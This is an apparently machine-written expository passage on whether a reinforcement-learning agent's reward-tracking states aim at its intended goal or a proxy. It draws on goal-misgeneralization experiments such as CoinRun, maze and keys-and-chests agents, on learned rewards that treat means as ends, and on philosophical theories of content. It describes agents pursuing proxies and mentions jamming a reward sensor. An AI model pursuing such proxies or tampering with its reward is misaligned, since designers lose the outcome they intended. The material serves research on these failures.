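# Whether a learning agent's reward-tracking states are aimed at its intended goal or a proxy

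## What it means to ask what a reward-tracking state is aimed at

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which the training process uses to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. Engineers have used this method to train agents to play Atari games and control robot arms, and they also use it to refine language models. Neuroscientists have borrowed the mathematics to describe how animals learn.

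An agent trained by reward often develops reward-tracking states, which are internal states that carry information about reward or about predictions of it. Some are estimates of future reward, and some register that reward was higher or lower than predicted. In a language model, some may encode what the grader (whatever scores the model's output) will score highly. The intended goal is the outcome that the people who set up the training wanted. During training, that outcome usually coincides with other things that predict reward equally well, so one can ask which of them a given reward-tracking state is about. It might be about the intended goal, or about a proxy, which is something else that went with reward during training.

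### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, a robot cleaning a flat is in some situation, such as in the hall with a half-full battery, and takes an action, such as driving into the kitchen. It then ends up in a new situation and receives a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts this with supervised learning, the method behind image classifiers, where the system guesses a label for a picture and then receives the correct one. A reward is only a score and doesn't include the correct answer. A good action may well score zero because its benefit comes several steps later.

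This is why most agents estimate value as well, the total future reward expected from a situation, usually with distant reward counted for less than near reward. Driving into the hall earns the robot nothing, but the hall has a high value if it leads to the kitchen and the kitchen is full of dust. The agent cannot observe values, so the training process corrects each estimate in the light of the next one. The size of the correction depends on the reward prediction error, also called the temporal difference error:

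error = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the present situation

The discount, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot's estimates are 3 for the hall and 6 for the kitchen. If the robot drives from the hall to the kitchen and earns nothing on the way, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, which is positive because the hall was better than its estimate. If the training process closes half the gap each time, the estimate for the hall rises to 4.2, then to 4.8, and settles near 5.4, where the error is zero. If the robot then picks up dust worth 6 in the kitchen and the run ends there, the error is 6 + 0 − 6 = 0, because the estimate already included that reward. If somebody swept the kitchen beforehand, the robot earns nothing there, so the error is 0 + 0 − 6 = −6 and the estimate for the kitchen falls.

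Butlin uses a version of the formula that assigns values to actions instead of situations, but the effect is the same. Over repeated runs, credit for a reward passes back along the chain of actions that led to it.

Many agents have two parts, a critic that estimates value and an actor that chooses actions. Both learn from the same prediction error. In the critic, learning shrinks the error towards zero by improving the predictions. In the actor, a positive error makes the action just taken more likely, and a negative error makes it less likely. In the simplest designs, the actor receives only the error that the critic computes, not the reward itself.

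### The goal, the reward function, the signal and the correlates

People speak loosely of "what the agent was trained to do", and the phrase can refer to any of four things.

The intended goal is what the designers want, in this case clean floors, and the robot has no direct access to what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this with a true reward function that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. The agent does not know this function and optimizes an approximation instead. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the designer may also observe more than the agent does. For example, an owner who looks under the sofa sees dust that the robot's sensors miss.

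The reward function is the rule that assigns numbers to outcomes. For the robot, it might give one point for every gram of dust that enters the bin. Designers can write the rule by hand, or they can have people choose between pairs of recorded behaviour, train a neural network to predict the choices, and derive the rule from the network. Researchers disagree about whether such a rule can capture every goal. The "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing expected cumulative reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, says that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) cites theoretical work according to which no reward signal can express some meaningful goals. If that is right, then for some goals the reward function will differ from the goal even if the designers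 make no mistakes.

The gap between the intended goal and the proxy is often an ordinary mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The learned function gave reward at the top rung, where the real reward was still to come, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent shuffled left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding and kept collecting learned reward without catching him.

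The reward signal is the number the agent actually receives. It normally equals what the reward function prescribes, but the two can differ because the function is a rule and the signal is a physical event in a machine. If the robot's dust sensor jams at a high reading, the signal stays high while no dust enters the bin. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that in the standard formalism an agent can influence its reward only through its actions. This restriction is a limited safeguard, since jamming a sensor is also an action.

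Lastly, correlates are features that accompanied reward in training although nobody wrote them into the reward function. If the dust in the training flat lay mostly in the kitchen, kitchen tiles were correlated with reward. Even if the reward function is faultless and the signal accurate, the agent may learn to head for the tiles. Similarly, the agent in the game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training.

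*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes one such relation precise by defining a proxy reward as one whose correlation with the true reward is greater than zero over the situations and actions that a given base policy produces (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). In its traffic example, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. The base policy matters because training changes the agent's behaviour, and the correlation may not hold under the new behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* both use "proxy" only for reward functions. In the wider sense, kitchen tiles and sensor readings are also proxies.

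### Carrying information and being about something

The needle on a fuel gauge moves with the level of fuel in the tank. Its position also varies with the height of a float, the current in a wire, the weight of the car and the distance driven since the last filling station. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a rough definition on which one thing carries information about another when the other causes it or reliably occurs with it. The needle carries information about all of these things in that sense, but the gauge is about the fuel and not the weight of the car. If the needle sticks at half while the tank runs dry, it no longer carries information about the fuel, but the driver can still complain that it is wrong because it is still about the fuel.

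Information alone cannot explain how a state could be wrong. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and, given the state, was certain to obtain. A state therefore cannot indicate a condition that is absent. A looser, statistical definition does not help much. If the tank is half full on 98 of the 100 days when a fuel gauge reads half, the correlation gives no basis for calling the other two readings mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her state were about whatever causes it, it would be about cats or small foxes, and she would have made no error. A state misrepresents when what it is about is absent or differs from how the state represents it, so her state can misrepresent the fox only if something makes it about cats alone.

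The cleaning robot is in the same position. When it enters a freshly swept kitchen, its value estimate jumps to 6. The jump carries information about tiles and about where dust used to be. If the state behind the jump is about dust, the robot has made an error, but if it is about tiles, the robot is correctly following something its designers did not care about. The wiring and the number are the same in both cases, so whether the robot is mistaken depends on the state's content, which is what the state is about.

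The gauge analogy is misleading in one respect. The gauge is about fuel because manufacturers built it and drivers read it with fuel in mind, but an account of how minds come to be about things would be circular if it relied on other minds in this way. The designers' intentions are not enough to determine what a trained agent's reward-tracking states are about. If they were, every such state would be about the intended goal, and training could never produce one aimed at a proxy. So a state's aim must depend at least partly on the agent's own history or workings.

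Butlin illustrates Dretske's theory with the example of a bird whose visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. At first the state only carries information about the pellets. The bird pecks at some, finds them good to eat, and learns to peck whenever the state occurs, in part because the state correlates with pellets. On Dretske's view, the state now represents red pellets because the bird uses it, even though its correlation with pellets is no better than before.

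Rusanen and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask what the raw reward signal is about. Sugar is rewarding to a capuchin monkey but not to a cat, and it is less rewarding to a monkey that has just eaten. They argue that a stimulus counts as rewarding because it produces the reward signal, so the question whether the signal is really about glucose, grapefruit or flies "simply does not arise". This argument is plausible for the raw signal, but it does not apply to value estimates, which can be too high or too low, and which Rusanen and colleagues themselves treat as representations of future reward. Reward is therefore another candidate for what a value estimate is about, alongside floors and tiles.

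### Describing and directing

The word "aimed" covers two relations. A belief that the kitchen is dusty has descriptive content, which describes how things are and is true or false. A desire for a clean kitchen has directive content, which specifies what to bring about and is satisfied or unsatisfied. Rusanen and colleagues credit the distinction to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who calls the two kinds indicative and imperative, and they count commands to the muscles as imperative. A belief that doesn't match the world needs correcting, but a mismatch between a desire and the world is remedied by acting and doesn't make the desire wrong.

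A value estimate can be read as a description or as a directive. As a description, the robot's estimate of 6 means "six units of reward lie ahead", which is false if only two arrive. As a directive, it means something like "get into the kitchen", which is unsatisfied, but not false, if the door is closed. Prediction errors are just as ambiguous, because they are used to correct the critic's forecasts and to change the actor's behavior.

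So an agent can go wrong in two ways that look the same from the outside. Suppose the robot keeps circling the spotless kitchen while dust gathers in the bedroom. Its goal may be clean floors, but a descriptive state misrepresents where the dust is. Better information would then send it to the bedroom. Or it may have a directive state whose condition of satisfaction is being on the tiles, in which case it could detect all the dust in the bedroom and still stay where it is.

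What one state directs can also differ from what the whole agent pursues. Butlin observes that a heart has a function but is not an agent and has no goals. Goals belong to whole systems, and on Butlin's account a system has them when its learning takes account of how present actions affect later inputs and works to increase reward over a whole episode. An agent can meet that condition even if none of its internal states is about reward. Butlin says this is not an account of what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

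### What remains to be settled

Informational and teleosemantic theories differ on what determines the target of a reward-tracking state. According to informational theories, a state is about what it reliably correlates with or depends on. According to teleosemantic theories, its content depends on the functions that selection or learning gave to it, or to the systems that make and use it. Both kinds of theory must also explain why the state has any content at all, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a separate problem that the debate has tended to neglect.

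As long as the correlations of training hold, clean floors, dust in the bin, the sensor reading and kitchen tiles all predict the same behaviour as candidate goals for a cleaning robot, so more training data of the same sort will not separate them. An experimenter can break the correlation, for example by spreading the dust in the bedroom, and watch where the robot goes. This reveals something about what the whole agent pursues, though quite different internal arrangements could produce the same route. An experimenter can also use a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity off a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows only that the activity carries information about the quantity, just as a fuel gauge's needle carries information about the car's weight even though the gauge measures fuel. Ablation, which means switching off part of the network to see what changes, comes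 nearer to showing what the agent uses a state for.

Correlation comes in degrees, and any correlation above zero qualifies under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. It does not follow that aboutness comes in the same degrees. If tiles and dust went together in 95 training runs out of 100, nobody would conclude that the robot's state is 95 per cent about dust. The state might be simply about dust, or about dust-or-tiles, like the woman's cat-or-small-fox, or there might be no fact that decides between them. But a robot may have several reward-tracking states, some about dust and some about tiles, that influence its next action to different extents. The robot as a whole could then be aimed at its intended goal to a degree, even if the content of each state were not a matter of degree.

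## What small agents pursue when the goal and its correlates come apart

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The experiments broke the correlation between goal and proxy in several small video games.

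### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known case is CoinRun, a side-view platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input. In every training level, the coin stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the run.

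For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward function was correct throughout, and the agent scored poorly by it. If the agent had died or got stuck, the researchers would have counted the result as a failure of capability. They regard such failures as less dangerous, because an incompetent agent can do harm only by accident.

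To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path across a grid of squares. Either an agent was heading for a particular square, or a "device" was following a fixed rule that assigned a move to whatever lay in front of it. A path straight to the place where the goal used to be had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, as high as a path to the goal's real position. A path that wandered at random from a new starting point had a probability of only 0.07. The calculation can therefore detect that behaviour is directed at a target, even one the designers did not intend. It soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and they carried it out only on the grid.

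An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it on its way to the end. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible, and their agent took the coin somewhat more often when it was visible. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so any attraction to the coin itself was weak in both experiments.

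Both groups then varied the position of the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it, and more randomness improved it further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the test levels, including the first 80%, where no coin had appeared in training.

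A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why a few exceptions can matter so much. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose true reward. If α is the share of such levels in training, and rewards are scaled so that each level's total lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere falls short of the best possible average by at most α. Real training ends with a policy within some small margin ε of the best, so if α is no larger than ε, that policy may be one that pursues the proxy. With random coins in 2% of levels, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 0.02 on average, so the CoinRun training seems to have been sensitive to differences at least that small. The theorem shows only that a proxy policy can survive training,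 and doesn't predict which policy training will find, because it doesn't account for what a network learns most easily.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's expected total reward and the best possible total. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, regardless of where the cheese is. Its regret is greatest when the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that looks for high regret will keep supplying such mazes until the mouse changes its behaviour. They prove that a policy within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of the best true reward on any later mix of levels. In their experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than those trained ordinarily, but did not always avoid misgeneralizing. The proof assumes that the designers can produce levels that distinguish the goal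 from the proxy, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI in *CoinRun*, using no reward from the new levels. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with displaced coins and recorded images. The algorithm compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses, that reward came from reaching the right-hand end or that it came from the coin. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the rewards under the two hypotheses. For another agent, a person looked at one typical image per hypothesis and picked the coin.

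| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude policy that only moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Agent with ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human choice between hypotheses | 71.70% |

Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm produces its hypotheses. Still, the experiment shows that the training data were ambiguous. Both hypotheses fitted every reward the agent had received, and a person had to choose which one the agent should follow.

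### Places, features and means

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent encounters it more often. Their other games show how much such proxies can differ.

In one maze, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner, so its proxy was a location. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a small amount of variation was enough. The difference may be that a mouse heading for the corner still gets close to any cheese nearby, whereas a randomly placed coin can be at the other end of the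 level.

In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked the way to the gem. If the designers wanted it to seek lines, it had learned a proxy, the colour yellow, but nothing in its training had favoured lines over yellow things.

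Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze to find out what such agents were detecting. They noticed a flaw in the original test: the program shrank each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to fix this, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

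The explanation is that computers store an image as red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red channel or the green one. If it relies on the green channel, a green line will attract it and a red one will not. On a black background, the agents divided about evenly between red and green lines, and this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on, so the same training procedure produced agents with different targets. "Yellow" was only the experimenters' description of what many of them pursued. The channels don't explain everything, since one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

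In the keys-and-chests game, an agent pursued keys, which were only a means to its reward. It got a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth having, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

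Shah and colleagues describe a related case in a three-dimensional world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a partner that knew the order, so it could earn reward by following the partner. The experimenters then substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, doing far worse than if it had moved at random. Its inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had all the information it needed to notice the mistake, but it did not use that information to decide what to do.

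### Rewards that treat means as ends

In the keys-and-chests game, the designers rewarded the intended goal, but the agent learned to pursue a means to it. The agent that stayed at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge also pursued a means, but its learned reward function rewarded doing so. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains how this can happen when people train a reward function by choosing between short recordings.

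If one recording ends with the character at the top of the ladder and another ends with it at the bottom, a person will probably choose the first, because the key is now within reach. In the paper's model, the choice depends on the rewards within the recording plus the value of its final situation. The usual learning method assumes that only the rewards within the recording count, so it treats the value of being at the top as reward already earned. If people make enough comparisons between single steps from the same starting situation, the learned reward function becomes the value function, apart from a constant. With longer recordings, it becomes a mixture of reward and value.

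The paper measures the mixture with a number β, greater than 0 and at most 1:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The learned reward may also differ by a constant or a change of scale, neither of which affects which policy is best. Even a small β can do harm, although it encourages progress towards the goal. Suppose an agent starts in a waiting state, where it earns nothing and stays for 100 steps on average. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which gives a reward of 20 and returns it to the waiting state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

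Now suppose the learned reward function gives +1 for the intermediate state instead of −1. A full round then earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, almost five times as much. But staying there loses 1 of true reward at every step, the worst possible result. The paper proves that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, this happens if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

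The ladder has the same structure. Getting the key and completing the level ends the game, so the agent can't earn that reward twice, but it can stay on the top rung indefinitely. The paper acknowledges that its formula is probably too strict to fit real learned reward functions exactly.

The agent on the ladder and the agent hoarding keys look alike, but when each is scored by the reward function that trained it, the ladder agent does well and the key-hoarding agent does badly. A low test score therefore suggests that the agent learned the wrong thing, while a high score with an unwanted result suggests that the reward function is at fault. But the ladder agent's high score doesn't show whether it was aimed at the rung or at the learned reward, because the two still coincided.

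### Two proxies in one agent

The evidence so far has come from what agents do, but Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic, the part that estimates value. The agent's network processes the screen image in a shared set of layers, and the actor and the critic both work from the same output.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without, and averaged its estimates of future reward. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. All the reward in training had come from coins, but the coin had always appeared beside the end wall, so the critic could predict reward without detecting coins. They also traced which pixels most influenced the estimates. The wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but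 the coin occasionally showed up, so it may have had a small influence that the averages conceal.

The critic's estimates may have tracked safety as well as the wall, since safety also correlated with reward. Discounting explains little of the rise in the estimates towards the end of the level, because training used a discount of 0.999 per step, at which a coin 100 steps away is still worth 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.0. More of the rise presumably reflects the falling risk of dying on the way.

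The next experiment tested whether the actor was seeking what the critic valued. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could walk through it and go farther than it ever had in training. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so if the actor had been heading for the situations the critic rated highest, the agent should have stopped at the wall or returned to it. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor's proxy was therefore moving right, which differed from the critic's proxy of being beside the wall.

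The actor learns from prediction errors that depend partly on the critic's estimates, but those errors could not have taught it the difference between "move right" and "move to the wall", because both called for the same actions throughout training. Moves to the right led to situations with higher estimates, which tended to make the errors positive and so strengthen moving right. There were no situations beyond the wall, so no negative error ever discouraged the agent from going further. Langosco and colleagues point out that, for this reason, an agent might pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

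Other work suggests that this divergence is not limited to CoinRun. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that an actor needs features for choosing actions and a critic needs features for predicting returns, and that the two can interfere with each other in a shared network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that actors and critics with separate networks systematically extracted different information about their environment. A critic's estimates are therefore weak evidence of what the agent will pursue. Theories of content also differ on whether the CoinRun critic's estimate was about the wall.

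### How training history shapes preferences

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict from agents' training what they would pursue. The agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes towards an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Eight copies of each agent then trained in a second stage, each copy on a different red or black object, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

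In the tests, each maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which gave 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent did 100 runs with each pair, and its preference was the proportion of runs in which it reached one object before the other. A run could also end after 200 steps without the agent reaching either object.

Nothing in the training required an agent to choose consistently between objects. It might have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores:

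chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the remaining cases, excluding near-ties. This figure comes from a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. The agents' preferences were thus largely coherent, even among objects they had never seen together.

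On average, shape influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to their convolutional network, a common type for processing images. That can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network and their agent chose colour over shape. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about colour channels, how the objects are drawn probably matters too.

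Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither earned any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For instance, after training on red diamonds and then red crosses, an agent valued red more than before but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

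Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. These numbers determine each object's value, and the simulated agent is more likely to reach an object with a higher value. Simulated training adjusts the numbers step by step to make the agent more likely to reach its training object. Because the objective includes a bonus for randomness, the training object's value stops rising at a fixed level, about 1.4 in the fitted model, at which the agent reaches the object about 80% of the time. Fitted coefficients determine how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.

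If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, the result is simple. Each stage of training closes the gap between the object's present value and 1.4, and divides the gain equally between the object's colour and its shape. Starting from zero, training on red diamonds gives red 0.7 and diamond 0.7. A red cross then already has a value of 0.7 because it is red, so only 0.7 remains to be gained in the second stage:

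| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red crosses only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

Diamonds keep their value, red becomes more valuable, and crosses gain only half as much value as they would have without the first stage. Brown and Young note that this resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if a familiar one already predicts the reward.

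The method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young disregarded the chance of reaching neither object. Although they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages reasonably well. A version that used only the last stage was right in 77.28% of cases, compared with 87.71% for the full method, so earlier training clearly matters. But a version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.10% of cases, almost as often as the full method. Most of the predictable variation therefore depends on which objects an agent trained on, and little of it on which came first.

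Brown and Young used one kind of game, network and training algorithm, and trained only one agent for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the random seed can reverse an agent's preference, so the general patterns are more reliable than the results for any particular agent.

### Directedness by degree

These experiments give some support to the idea that an agent can be aimed at its intended goal to a degree. In the simplified calculation, an agent that trains on blue diamonds and then on red crosses ends up with a value of 1.4 for both, though only the crosses earned reward in the last stage. Real agents learn some features more easily than others, so their values would rarely be equal. Such an agent still pursues both the intended goal and a proxy, and the difference between their values measures how strongly it favours one over the other.

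How often an agent reaches its goal is a poor measure of what it is pursuing. The ordinary CoinRun agent in Armstrong and colleagues' test got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a policy that ignored coins still got it in 55.50%. Accidents can also make a preference look weaker than it is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated a rate of 80% as a full preference.

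Agents sometimes pursue a proxy only partially. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent is rewarded for eating apples and penalized when a monster catches it, and it can collect shields for protection. Some agents were trained in runs of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. This training was consistent with a range of goals, from preferring shields only while there were monsters to always preferring them. In tests of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long runs but did not ignore apples completely, which put them somewhere in the middle of the range.

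Behaviour of this kind could come from one internal state that combines several features or from several competing states. Brown and Young inferred their ten numbers from behaviour, so their results are compatible with both possibilities. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the internal activity of an agent that had several goals depending on context, including the cheese and the top right corner of the maze. Of 128 channels about halfway through the network, 11 tracked the cheese's position. When the experimenters replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's behaviour changed. In this agent at least, an identifiable group of states carried information about the intended goal and influenced the route, though the agent also had other goals.

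The CoinRun agent can't be placed on a single scale in this way. Its critic favoured the wall and its actor favoured moving right, but the agent went through the wall every time. The critic's estimates affect the actor only through learning, and the agent was not learning during the test. If training had continued beyond the wall, the critic's falling estimates would have produced negative prediction errors, and the actor would presumably have begun to learn to stop or turn back.

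## Informational theories: a state is about what it correlates with

The CoinRun critic's estimates rose near the end wall, and the coin stood beside that wall throughout training. To find out whether such a state is about the coin or the end of the level, one could measure which of the two it correlates with. Informational theories of content try to turn this idea into a definition of what a state is about. They use only physical and statistical facts, so that they don't explain what one mind's states are about by appeal to another mind.

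### From certainty to probability

Dretske's strict definition, on which a state carries information only about what it makes certain, comes from his *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give the condition in full. A state R carries the information that S if

P(S | R) = 1, while P(S) < 1

Both probabilities are conditional on some background facts, such as the wire in a fuel gauge being unbroken. The second half of the condition excludes anything that was already certain.

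Dretske also wanted the connection to be lawful, so that it covers cases that could have arisen as well as those that did. A state that carries the information that an animal is a horse also carries the information that it is a mammal and has a heart. Dretske took the most specific piece of information as the content, which makes the state about horses. This rule doesn't help with CoinRun, because the coin and the end of the level each guaranteed the other in the training levels, so neither was more specific.

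Hardly any two conditions in nature meet the standard of certainty, and later theories lower it. According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Brian Skyrms's successor to Dretske's account requires only that a signal change the probabilities of some states of the world, and the signal's content consists of all the changes it makes to those probabilities. Suppose half the animals in a district are horses, but 95% of the animals that trigger a given state are horses. The state raises the probability that the animal is a horse from 0.5 to 0.95, so it carries information about horses by Skyrms's standard but not by Dretske's.

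But the lower standard allows a state to be about too many things. Artiga and Sebastián note that activity in the eye's light-sensitive cells raises the probability that light is striking the retina, but also that the sun is out, that the person is awake and that the shops are open. To assign each state a single object, a theory has to select the strongest of these connections, which requires a measure of strength.

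### The coin and the end of the level in bits

The usual measure is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to settle a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Imagine a state in a CoinRun agent that fires in 95 of 100 frames from the end of a level and in 5 of 100 other frames, a frame being a single image of the screen. Half of all frames come from the end, so without looking at the state one has an even chance of guessing which kind a frame is. If the state fires, the probability that the frame comes from the end rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If the state is silent, the probability that it comes from elsewhere rises by the same amount. In 95% of frames the state points the right way, which is worth log₂(0.95/0.5), or 0.926 bits. In the other 5% it points the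 wrong way, which costs 3.322 bits, since log₂(0.05/0.5) is −3.322. The average is

0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.322 ≈ 0.71 bits

The state carries 0.71 bits of information about the end of the level. As long as the coin is always at the end and nowhere else, the state carries the same 0.71 bits about the coin.

Now suppose a programmer places the coin at random, so that it appears in half of the frames from the end and half of the other frames. The agent stays the same, and its state still responds to the end exactly as before.

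| Share of frames with a random coin | Bits about the coin | Bits about the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| All | 0 | 0.71 |

With random coins in 2% of frames, the presence of a coin fails to match being at the end in only 1% of frames, because half of the random placements happen to agree with the old rule. That is enough to produce a small difference between the state's correlation with the coin and its correlation with the end. With no random coins, there is no difference, because the training frames with a coin are exactly the frames from the end. Any measure of correlation computed on the training data alone then gives the same result for both.

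A different difficulty is that the state's information about the coin can change when nothing inside the agent does. In the last row of the table, it has fallen from 0.71 bits to zero. If content were the same thing as information, a programmer could change what the state is about by editing the levels.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find a similar limit in comparisons between neural networks. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that large networks come to organize their inputs in similar ways because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence is that two networks tend to represent the same pairs of inputs as alike. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity cannot establish what a state in either network is about, because it doesn't distinguish what the state is about from things that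 correlate with it. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that the number of possible chance correlations between a network's activity and a given property grows with the network's size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

### A cow on a dark night

Informational theories have trouble with imperfect correlates as well as perfect ones. Suppose a person has an internal state, H, that horses normally cause. One dark night a cow causes H, and the person mistakes the cow for a horse. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this everyday mistake to show that causal and informational theories cannot account for mistakes.

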